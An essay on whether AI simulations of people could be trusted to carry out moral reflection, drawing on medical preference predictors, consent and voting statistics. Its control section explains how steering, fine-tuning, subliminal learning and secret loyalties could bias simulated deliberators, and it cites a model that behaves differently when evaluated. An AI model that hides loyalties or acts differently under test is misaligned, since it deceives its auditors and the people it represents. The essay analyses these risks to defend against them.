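Elena, a nurse, believes that nobody may ever kill an innocent person, even to save several others. Her simulation reports that after a thousand years of thought she would give this belief up, and it supplies an argument that she cannot follow. The report may still be evidence. Suppose Elena thinks there is a 10% chance that her belief is mistaken. She also thinks that a thousand years of honest reflection would lead her to drop it with a probability of 80% if it is mistaken and 20% if it is sound. A perfect forecast that she would drop it should then raise her 10% to

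0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

If the simulation's report depends on what she would conclude only half the time, and is otherwise a coin toss, the figure is 17%. If the report is unrelated to what she would conclude, the figure stays at 10%. On these numbers, even a perfect forecast leaves her thinking that she is probably right, and so would an emulation's report. She has a reason to look for a shorter version of the argument, but not to start acting as if killing were sometimes permissible. Yudkowsky's advice to heed a distant self's warnings more readily than its demands also favours caution, because acting on the report would mean dropping a prohibition.

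The calculation assumes that Elena's belief can be mistaken. If her values are simply whatever she cares about, a forecast that she would come to care about other things may give her no more reason to change than a forecast that she will like different music when she is old.

### Text that nobody stands behind

Elena could instead treat the argument as she would treat an expert's opinion. People accept most of what they know on someone else's word, because checking it themselves would be too hard. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by TsviBT, explains why this is reasonable. Someone who asserts a claim implies that they believe it for good reasons, will correct it if they learn more, and will answer questions about it. They also stake some of their reputation, so listeners can track how often they are right and on which subjects. TsviBT argues that nobody does any of this for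 a language model's text. Two identical texts can therefore deserve different responses if only one reports what a person found out.

The essay is mainly about people who publish a model's text as if someone had written it. A simulation's operators could label its output honestly, but Elena would still have no one to question. The simulation would answer her, but each answer would be another prediction of what she would say and might not give the real reason for the earlier conclusion. TsviBT adds that even if language models turn out to have minds, what they write for a person is not that person's testimony. If a simulation of Elena believed its argument, the testimony would therefore be its own.

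An obvious reply is that an argument, like a proof, is good or bad regardless of who produced it. One reader of the essay recalls a fantasy role-playing game in which the players solved a logic puzzle while staying in character, so playing a part need not prevent real thinking. If Elena's simulation described, in one paragraph, a case where Elena already accepts killing an innocent person, she could consider the case herself without having to trust anyone.

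The reply fails when the argument is too long to check. A thousand years of thought at the speed of speech comes to about 33 billion words, which Elena would need 600 years to read at 250 words a minute for ten hours a day. The simulation could write a summary, but if the summary had 5,000 steps, one of them unsound, and she checked 500 at random, she would have a 90% chance of missing the bad one. Computers can check very long mathematical proofs, but no program can check whether an exception to a moral rule is justified. When people can't check an argument, they ask who made it and how reliable that person has been, and accepting the reply would mean ignoring both.

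People trust a thermometer, which asserts nothing, because its readings have agreed with those of other thermometers. Someone could trust a simulation in the same way if it had a record of being right about similar questions, but no such record exists for the results of a thousand years of moral thought.

TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens as a person checks and corrects a model's text, and that the person can vouch for the text by the end.

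### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

Medicine has the most developed practice of acting on forecasts of this kind. In many countries, when adult patients lose the capacity to decide, a surrogate, usually a relative, is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. This rule is called substituted judgement. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that surrogates do only slightly better than chance at applying it when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. The paper opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

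In 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program that would predict a patient's treatment choices from surveys of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that it would ignore the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on material such as one patient's emails, medical records and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. It would also predict how certain the patient was and how she would want others to decide for her.

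The P4 does not exist yet, but Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they are working on a prototype in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They also cite a related system by Starke and colleagues, which uses other machine-learning methods. It reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, at least as high as typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy.

Much of the debate is about whether accuracy is enough. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that delivering the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting a patient's autonomy. He thinks other goods could justify tools that predict a patient's choices, such as honouring the patient's identity or easing the burden on relatives. One of his arguments is that if acting on presumed values respected autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo because the patient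 would probably have approved. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, answer that a competent patient's current choices clearly take priority. They would use a prediction only when the patient can't choose, to respect the autonomy the patient once had.

This answer counts against premise 6. Elena is a competent adult who can say what she thinks, so by the standard of the P4's defenders, her present belief takes priority over any forecast. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) discusses whether predictors might one day also overrule the considered preferences of competent patients, but does not advocate this.

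The medical practice applies better to targets who cannot answer, such as Igor Kiriluk, the dead researcher whom a friend's software imitates. If a decision cannot wait and people want it to reflect his views, a forecast may be the best they can get. But the P4 is supposed to infer values that a patient already held when last competent, while a simulated long reflection would forecast values that the target has never held. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly distinguishes a patient's preferences about a future illness from the preferences of the person who will have it. It cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

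Reasons also matter more in long reflection than in decisions about a patient's treatment. Starke and Jox, two critics of the P4, objected that a language model would not understand the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient wants treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. This is a fair point about a feeding tube, because that decision concerns the patient's own body. But a verdict on how humanity should use other star systems concerns everyone, and people asked to accept it will want to know the reasons.

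*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) poses a dilemma for the use of a personalized patient preference predictor (P4). If a patient's records show her views on the treatment, her relatives would do better to read them in her own words, with the date and context. If the records don't show her views, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, but its output appears to be her own view. Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them verbatim. The dilemma may be too strict for medicine, where a model could combine many small hints that no relative would notice. The objection is harder to answer in a long reflection, because the target's records would cover very few of the questions.

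Even an accurate forecast might not satisfy the person being simulated, because people sometimes care about who makes a decision as well as what the decision is. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. Similarly, Elena might rather work out her own morality, with some mistakes, than have a machine do it for her.

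### Consent to being simulated

Elena might also object to being simulated at all. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a minimal test for "digital duplicates" of real people. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* lists its five conditions as consent, minimal positive value, transparency, harm mitigation and contextual integrity. In his summary, *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), Danaher asks whether anyone should ever agree to be copied, and says that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate. The law may not require consent. In ScienceNews' *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, a researcher who thinks builders should always obtain consent says that nothing legally stops them from proceeding without it.

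Consent to a simulated long reflection would be unusually hard to give. A surgeon can describe the risks of an operation, but nobody can tell the person being simulated what conclusions the simulation will produce after a thousand years. It may produce arguments, in that person's name and style, for something they find abhorrent. Meaningful consent would therefore have to include a right to stop the simulation and to disown its results.

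Agreeing to be simulated is also different from agreeing to accept the outcome. Elena might allow the simulation as an experiment without letting it replace her vote. Even if she promised to adopt whatever it concludes, the medical comparison suggests that she could take this back. An advance directive, a document in which patients state their wishes for treatment, takes effect only once they can no longer decide, and they can change it until then. Even a firm promise from Elena would not give anyone else a reason to accept her simulation's conclusions.

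*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, by Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, includes recently deceased and historical people among those whom such systems imitate. The dead cannot consent to this. The builder of the Kiriluk model had permission from Kiriluk's mother and guessed that Kiriluk himself would have agreed. Asking the model would not help, because a yes would be another forecast from the simulation whose legitimacy is in doubt.

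### Whether moral insight needs feeling

Some people would reject a simulation's moral conclusions even if the person it simulates had consented, because they think moral insight depends on felt experience. On this view, someone who had never been in pain could learn that people avoid it but would not fully grasp why it is bad. A simulation that feels nothing would be in the same position, so they would reject its judgment if it concluded that some kind of suffering matters less than the person thought.

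A simulation's own descriptions of grief or pity do not show that it feels them. When Balzac wrote about his character Lucien weeping over a dead lover, he may have felt a little of the grief, but he could also think about how to end the sentence. A novelist learns to produce a grieving person's words by a simpler process than grieving. A language model may learn an even simpler one, since its training rewards it only for predicting the words. If people who stub a toe almost always say "ouch", a model can learn to write "ouch" from that pattern, without anything like pain.

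Some writers seem to feel a great deal for their characters. Flaubert reportedly tasted poison in his mouth while writing Emma Bovary's suicide. The argument about shortcuts shows that a model's words are poor evidence of whether it feels anything, but does not prove that it feels nothing.

It also leaves open whether someone must have the relevant feelings to draw a moral conclusion. A surgeon who has never had an operation can learn from patients how bad the recovery is, and a language model has learned from far more such accounts than any surgeon. This works for experiences that people have described, but a long reflection might also have to decide whether life in an entirely new state of mind would be worth living. A being with feelings could try the new state, while a simulation without them would have to guess from descriptions of other states.

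Emulations seem to have the advantage here, but they could lose it if engineers treat an emulation as a mapping from inputs to outputs and keep simplifying it so that it needs less computation. They could replace the process that involves pain with a shorter one that still produces "ouch". The emulation would still say it was conscious, so people might not notice the change. If each emulated person needs tens of thousands of chips, the pressure to simplify will be strong. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the simplified version would no longer be an emulation.

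### Ratification by living people

Living people could make a simulation's forecast their own conclusion by thinking it through. A ratification rule would require them to do so. The simulation would propose one step at a time, with its reasons and the best objections to them, and would continue only if living people endorsed the step. This fits MacAskill's wish that people continue to decide what is right and wrong while AI systems supply arguments.

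Medicine has a small-scale version of ratification. Ballantyne and Style, whose suggestion Earp and colleagues welcome, would have a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) draft a patient's advance directive while the patient can still correct and approve it. The directive's authority then comes from the patient's approval, even though a model drafted it. Ratification would also catch many of the simulation's errors before later steps depended on them.

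The cost is speed. Let Y be the number of simulated years, k how many times faster than a person the simulation thinks, and ρ the time that living people need to follow and judge the reasoning, as a share of the simulated time. If the simulation waits for their verdict at each step, the whole process takes

T = Y/k + ρY

A faster model reduces only the first term. The table gives the result for 10,000 years of thought at 1,000 times human speed.

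| Time people need, as a share of simulated time | Total time |
|---|---|
| None (no ratification) | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 20 years |
| 1% | 110 years |
| 10% | 1,010 years |

At 1%, the people who ratified the first steps would die before the last ones. Their successors would have grown up with the early conclusions and might find it hard to question them. Many people could check different parts of a step at the same time. Each would have to trust the others about the parts they had not read, but the others would be people who could answer questions and had reputations to lose.

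People may approve every step separately and still reject where the steps lead. Elena might agree to 20 small exceptions to her rule against killing, each seeming reasonable after the one before, and arrive at a view she would have rejected at the start. She could guard against this by comparing each new position with her original one as well as with the last, and by keeping the right to go back.

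She would still be unable to ratify the argument she could not follow, so the reflection would have to stop there or go on without her endorsement. She could ask someone cleverer to judge the argument, but she would then be accepting its conclusion on that person's word.

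## How control of the model can steer the deliberators

When Elena relies on a cleverer friend, she can ask what the friend stands to gain from the conclusion, but with a simulation she would have to ask who controls the model. Premise 7 is that no controller can steer the simulations' conclusions without outsiders noticing. This doesn't require a neutral model. If builders announce that they have made every simulated person more patient, for example, other people can object or discount the results.

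### One set of weights for everyone

Suppose a government simulates a thousand citizens. Each simulation has its own record of interviews and letters, but a single language model writes the words for all of them, so a change to its weights affects all thousand at once. A thousand emulations would each have their own wiring and synapse strengths. Someone could still bias them all by changing the software that runs them, such as the rule for strengthening synapses, but an engineer could read that rule as a set of equations. Reading a language model's billions of weights doesn't reveal its biases.

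Let tᵢ be person i's real support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulation's answer is

xᵢ = tᵢ + b + eᵢ

where eᵢ is an error peculiar to that simulation and b is an error that all the simulations share. If the individual errors are independent and have a typical size σ, they leave an error of about σ/√n in the average of n simulations. The shared error stays at b. The table assumes that σ is 20 points and b is 5.

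| Simulated people | Individual error left in the average | Shared error left in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 |

With a thousand simulations, an analyst who allowed only for errors specific to each simulation would report a margin of error of about 1.2 points, but the average would be off by 5 points.

An error of 5 points can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose real support for a policy averages 47, with a standard deviation of 20, and everyone above 50 votes yes. About 44% of people would vote yes. If the model adds 5 points to everyone's support, 54% of the simulations vote yes. Anna and Ben remain as far apart as before, and the losing side is still large. An observer might take this disagreement as a sign that nobody had interfered.

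A real change to a model would not move everyone equally, and would probably have more effect on people with thin records.

### Influence through training

A controller's first chance to steer the deliberators is in choosing the text for pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Researchers can study how characters form at this stage with persona vectors. Like the Assistant Axis, these are directions in a model's activations, but each represents a single trait, such as cruelty.

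Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for vectors representing four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished assistant model still strengthened the traits. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour barely worked by the end of pretraining. The researchers attribute such differences to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. If they are right, whoever selects the text influences which characters a model can play well, before anyone chooses a person to simulate.

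Training text can also change one particular character. Marks and colleagues report that Berglund's team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although the training included no examples of it doing so. Similarly, training a model on many articles claiming that Clara had softened on crime might make simulated Clara softer on crime, even if nothing in her own letters supported the claim.

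The next influence is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that training on sample answers suppressed only impoliteness. Evil and sycophancy declined after a later stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in two open models. Seventeen of the traits concerned how a clinician treats patients, and a psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of them as desirable. Both models showed the same six traits by default, including empathy and epistemic humility, and all six were among the psychologist's seven. These are good defaults for an assistant, but they would be errors in a simulation of someone who is brusque and sure of himself. Neither model was playing a real person in these tests, so a detailed record of the person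 might override the defaults.

Fine-tuning can change much more than the builder intends. In experiments on emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Marks and colleagues explain that training on an answer makes a model more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Training on the same insecure code did not make the model broadly malicious when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code, because complying was then not evidence of bad character. On this account, a builder who trained the shared model on courtroom arguments to improve its legal reasoning might also make all thousand citizens more combative.

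Training a model on relevant data can still produce flawed simulations. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) simulated 277 philosophers from their professional profiles and compared the simulations' answers to 100 questions with the philosophers' stated views. They then fine-tuned one of their models on philosophers' survey answers. This made the strengths of the correlations between the model's answers more realistic overall, but on 15 questions the model gave every simulated philosopher the same answer.

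Training text can pass on harmful traits without looking harmful. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 discovery by Cloud's team. The team told one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers. A second model trained on the remaining output sometimes became obsessed with cats too. This could matter for simulations because some builders plan to train on text written by models, such as the paraphrases and commentary in Branwen's proposal. A trait might then pass to the simulated people without a reviewer seeing any sign of it in the text.

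Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. It occurred when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a trained model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standard instruction as the training, but in only 13% when the test used no instruction, compared with a baseline of 9%. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but a tester who uses a different prompt from the one in training could miss the trait.

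### Influence while the simulations run

A controller who cannot change the weights can still change the prompt. Whoever assembles Clara's record decides whether to include her father's letters, and whoever writes the instructions can make her stubborn or receptive, as the ChangeMyView experiment showed.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter. Cummins simulated 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The 252 versions of the simulation differed in the model, the settings for randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and how many questions the model answered at once. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 for the real people and ranged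 from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. In the most accurate version it was 0.24, and raising only the randomness setting changed this to −0.18.

The sample was small, so even real people provide only a rough benchmark. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But differences in who was sampled cannot explain why the simulations' results varied, since they all imitated the same 85 people. The results still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 with the randomness setting at zero.

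Cummins also repeated part of a study by Argyle's team in 66 ways, using 500 of its survey respondents. The simulations' scores for reproducing the real associations between answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original simulations. Researchers could defend most of the choices behind these results, so a controller could choose a convenient version and justify it.

Another method leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. While the model is writing, a controller can add a multiple of a persona vector v to its activations h:

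h ← h + αv

A larger α usually makes the trait stronger, up to a point. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) constructs a vector for altruism from the difference between a small model's altruistic and non-altruistic responses. If someone added such a vector to every simulated citizen during a debate on foreign aid, the citizens would share an error in favour of giving more. However, Zeng and colleagues found that adding vectors had the largest effects on traits the models did not show by default, such as sycophancy, and little effect on traits they already showed strongly.

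The choice of model also matters, because different models distort people in different ways. The table gives the typical errors of three of the models Shi and Haupt tested, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error.

| Model | Applied ethics | Philosophy of religion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.69 |

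Whoever controls the simulations could try several models and keep the one whose errors best suited their aims. Newer models are not always better. For example, GPT-5.1 reproduced the relationships between philosophers' answers slightly less well than the older GPT-4o. The deliberators could also change by accident. If a company retired a model during a reflection, every simulation that ran on it would have to continue on another.

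Even with everything else fixed, a controller can run the simulated assembly many times and publish only one result, and the published transcript could be genuine. If 20% of runs end in favour of a proposal, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs will.

Cummins's results show how easily researchers can make simulations look good by choosing among versions. A version passed the test if it estimated the correlation in one half of the real sample better than the other half did. On average, 45% of the versions passed. But at least one passed in 99.7% of the random splits, so a researcher who chose a version after seeing the results could almost always claim that it had outperformed real people.

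### Tilt that nobody intended

Many of these influences can operate without anyone planning them. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave several current models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their positions on major questions. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most of the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different.

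The models tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism, and to treat reasons as more basic than value in ethics. Their answers resembled the groups of views that Freeborn calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". He suggests that training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) may explain these positions. He is cautious about calling them beliefs, because models often play a role and may change their answers under pressure.

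These positions could affect a long reflection. Philosophers who explain reasons in terms of value often ask which future would contain the most good. Those who start from reasons can more easily hold that some acts are wrong even if they lead to a better future.

A simple formula shows how a default view could leak into a simulation:

x = w × r + (1 − w) × d

Here r is the answer that the person's record supports, d is the model's default answer, and w is how strongly the record determines the result. Suppose the citizens' average support for eating meat is 70 out of 100 and the model's default is 30. The simulated average is 66 if w is 0.9 and 38 if w is 0.2. Since w would presumably fall as the reflection moved further from anything in the records, a leaning in the model that is barely noticeable in a survey could dominate the later conclusions.

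The same formula implies that the default would pull people's opinions closer together. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports a strong effect of this kind in simulated answers to an American survey question about abortion. More than 95% of people gave the same answer in 40% of the demographic subgroups in the real survey, compared with 80% of them in simulations run on GPT-4 and on a large Llama model. Shi and Haupt similarly found that philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as their simulations' answers. But observers cannot rely on reduced variation to detect a tilt, because adding 5 points to everyone's answer leaves the variation unchanged.

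A tilt can also affect one group more than others. In the full PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason. All seven models in Shi and Haupt's simulations exaggerated this gap, producing an average of 69 points. The ideological distortion that Peng and colleagues found in their digital twins may be another unintended tilt.

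### Deliberate steering

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group could seize power in the future using AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A forum summary of the report suggests that the head of a company could use advanced AI to install loyalties that others cannot find. A simulated long reflection would also be an attractive target for this method. A model could simulate Clara faithfully when she thinks about prisons, then favour its owner when the thousand citizens debate who should control the resources of other star systems.

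Deliberate steering is harder to find than an accidental bias, because the person responsible has a reason to hide it from tests. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua's team trained a model on documents stating that the model adds type hints, a kind of label in Python code, only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. If a model can behave differently in a test, simulated people who seem faithful when tested may not be faithful in the real reflection.

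The distinction between deliberate and accidental bias is not always clear. A developer that never intended any bias might discover by accident that its model makes simulated citizens friendlier to AI companies, then decide not to correct it. A shared error of 5 points does the same damage to the result whatever its cause.

### What the defences catch and miss

One defence is to simulate everyone on several companies' models and trust only the conclusions on which they agree. This works best if the models make unrelated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven makers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 people as correct. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

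k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. By Kohli's estimate, human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar tasks.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, since the three pairs of models with the most strongly correlated errors each combined models from different companies. Having the models reason step by step made the correlation stronger.

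The same formula applies to people simulated on one model. If the shared error is typically 5 points and the individual errors are typically 20, the correlation between two simulations' errors is 25 / (25 + 400), or about 0.06. A thousand simulated citizens would then be worth about 17 independent ones.

Kohli's models classified sentences rather than imitating people or discussing ethics, but other research also finds that models resemble one another. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Jiang's team found strikingly similar responses from different models to open-ended requests, and that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to creativity tests more alike than people's. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of language-model judges preferred stories by reasoning models in 98% of pairs, while people preferred them in only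 55%. All five versions of the judge shared this bias. The models in the ChangeMyView study also agreed with one another more than with the people whose reactions they were predicting.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It compared 37 models' simulated answers to questionnaires about work. The models' answers had an average similarity score of 0.73 with one another, about the same as their typical score of 0.71 with people's answers. But averaging all the models' answers lowered the score with people to 0.56, worse than any single model, because averaging removed the differences between respondents.

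Using several models therefore gives little protection against a bias that most companies' training produces. It should work better against a secret loyalty, since one company's rivals would have no reason to install the same loyalty in their models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the models disagreed, people would have a reason to investigate, though the disagreement would not show which model was right.

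Open weights let outsiders repeat a published run. If the operators also publish their prompts, settings and software, outsiders have a good chance of noticing an undisclosed change to the activations or a switch to another version. Open models are also easier to study. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could trace persona vectors through OLMo-3's pretraining because its developers had published intermediate versions. Nief and colleagues worked on open models partly because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning. But publishing the weights does not reveal a loyalty trained into them beforehand. It also lets anyone produce an altered Clara and claim it is the faithful one, so people would need a trusted record of which version was the original.

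Another defence is to register runs in advance, as Clara's builders would register the conditions they choose. Cummins recommends that researchers first state what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with, and what would count as success. They should also report the results of all reasonable versions of the simulation.

If they need a single version, they should choose it using one part of the human data and test it on the rest. When Cummins tried this with the 85 people, the version that did best on the first half was off from the real correlation by only 0.003 there, but by 0.38 on the second half. With the 500 respondents from Argyle's survey, the chosen version's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

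Registration does not protect against a bias in the model's weights, because every registered run would have the same bias. It also does not show whether a controller tried the runs privately before registering them. An outside body could make these private trials less useful by choosing some of the questions and reading material after registration.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits for secret loyalties. Persona vectors could help auditors find which traits a model shows by default and which are easy to strengthen, although Zeng and colleagues regard their own classification as coarse. Auditors can only search for traits they have thought of, and they may not have thought of a preference for one company's interests. They could test for such a preference by giving the simulated citizens a proposal that benefits one company, then giving fresh copies the same proposal with another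 company's name. They would need to explain any consistent difference in the responses. This test would miss a loyalty that favoured policies that help the owner but don't name the owner. Auditors should also run their tests inside full deliberations with the real prompts, because experiments by Hua's and Nief's teams show that behaviour can depend on the setting.

The remaining defence is to compare simulations with the living people they represent. This can expose a shared error from any source, even if every company's model has it. If individual errors are typically 20 points, a shared tilt of 5 points is hard to see in one person's simulation. Averaging the differences between simulated and real answers for 400 people would reduce the uncertainty from individual errors to about 1 point, which makes the tilt easy to detect. Averaging the simulations' conclusions would not remove it.

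A small bias that accumulates is harder to detect. If a model shifts everyone's views by 0.1 points at each step of a reflection, researchers would need about 160,000 people to detect the change reliably after one step. After 50 steps, the shift would be 5 points and 400 people would be enough, provided that individual errors had not grown. But those 400 people would have to complete the same 50 steps themselves, which could take months. Their answers could not reveal a loyalty that affects only a question reached centuries into the simulated reflection.

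## Comparison with emulations, living deliberators and AI that imitates no one

Simulations could fail to meet several premises and still be the best deliberators available, if every alternative were worse. The alternatives are AI that reasons about values without imitating anyone in particular, living people advised by AI, and emulations, which humanity would have to wait for.

### Teaching an AI to do philosophy as people do

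An AI can think about ethics without imitating a particular person. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, asks what such an AI would have to be like.

Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as working out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases. For example, philosophers once proposed that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a clock at three o'clock and it shows three, but only because it stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Their belief is true and justified, yet most people would deny that they know the time. A philosopher can revise the definition or overrule the intuition in search of a reflective equilibrium between them. He sees a similar problem in machine learning, where builders need a system to behave well on inputs unlike any in its training.

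His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case, and an AI that can predict people's responses will face much harder ones. It may foresee that a person will say yes to a question phrased one way and no if it is phrased another way. Asking the person which phrasing is fair raises the same problem. The AI has to extend the concept of manipulation by itself, and people would want it to do so in a way they would endorse.

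Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do it. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, because an AI that is better than people at everything will be better at this too. He worries more about the disposition. A superintelligence could know how people would extend a concept and still extend it differently, just as an anthropologist can know which foods a village forbids and still eat them at home.

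An AI that imitates no one might extend our ethics differently than we would without making a mistake. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our present moral practices to, say, medical experiments on pigs. People may still care which way an AI chooses, because one of them is theirs. He thinks different alien species might well converge on similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, since there are facts about what the technology will do, but might not converge on a way of doing ethics. If so, teaching an AI ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics. Somebody would also have to decide whose culture, since people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value.

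This argument favours learning from people, but not necessarily from one person. Carlsmith would train AIs on examples of people applying principles to new situations and on expert judgements of philosophical reasoning, then let the AIs reflect in a contained setting and study the conclusions they reach. Builders would not need most of premises 2 to 4, because they would not have to show that the AI predicts what Clara would say. However, they could no longer check the AI's answers by asking Clara, which is the only check those premises allow.

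Carlsmith wants people to build AIs that follow instructions and help with the next few steps, rather than build an AI, let it reflect without limit and then hand it the future. But he thinks some of these next steps, such as early rules for settling space, could have permanent effects.

### Selecting good reasoners

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a more ambitious case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organization Forethought. He gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AIs would likely at least get closer than humans.

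He is optimistic partly because evolution selected people for having children, and their ability to reason about time or knowledge was a by-product. Developers who aim directly at philosophical ability should therefore be able to produce more of it. He rates current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students at philosophy.

One of his proposals is a ladder of evaluators. Recognizing excellent philosophy is easier than writing it, so human philosophers could grade AIs that are slightly better than themselves. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion. Builders could run several ladders and trust the answers that the ladders converged on.

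Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladders might never converge, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubts that AIs can evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires. They also discuss the risk that graders will reject moral conclusions that look weird. A panel in Aristotle's Athens might have marked down the case against slavery as absurd and badly reasoned. Agreement between ladders would also be weaker evidence than it appears if their AIs made correlated errors, as Kohli's nine models did.

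The essay's other main proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent AIs to reason by different rules. One might trust intuitions more than another, or accept a worse fit with the data for the sake of a simpler theory. The builders would score all of them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to the best performer or combine the answers of several that had done well.

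An AI's record in one field may not carry over to another. If one AI trusts simple principles and another trusts intuitions about particular cases, the first will probably do better in physics, where human intuitions about very small or very fast things are often wrong. Success there is a poor reason to let it overrule the intuition that nobody may torture a child to entertain a crowd. Bentham's Bulldog raises this objection himself and answers that the plan still gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. But even the best available method might not be good enough to settle permanent questions.

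A simulation has no comparable advantage here, since it also answers questions whose answers can't be checked. Shulman's plan at least tests how an AI reasons, while survey tests of simulations mostly measure whether they predict people's opinions.

### The evidence from human progress

Wei Dai argues in reply to plans of this kind that we can be fairly confident at least some humans are able to make philosophical progress, because some have, but that we have no such record for a new kind of mind. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai warns that an AI may look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of what human philosophers do.

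Dai's 2024 post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* explains why those parts might be hard to learn. At the time, image generators could produce convincing landscapes but gave people six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, and good philosophy is scarce too. But anyone can count fingers, photograph more hands or describe how a hand works, so Dai expected developers to fix the problem. Image generators have since improved greatly. In philosophy, by contrast, good examples are slow to produce, experts disagree about which ones are good, and no one has an explicit theory of what makes them good.

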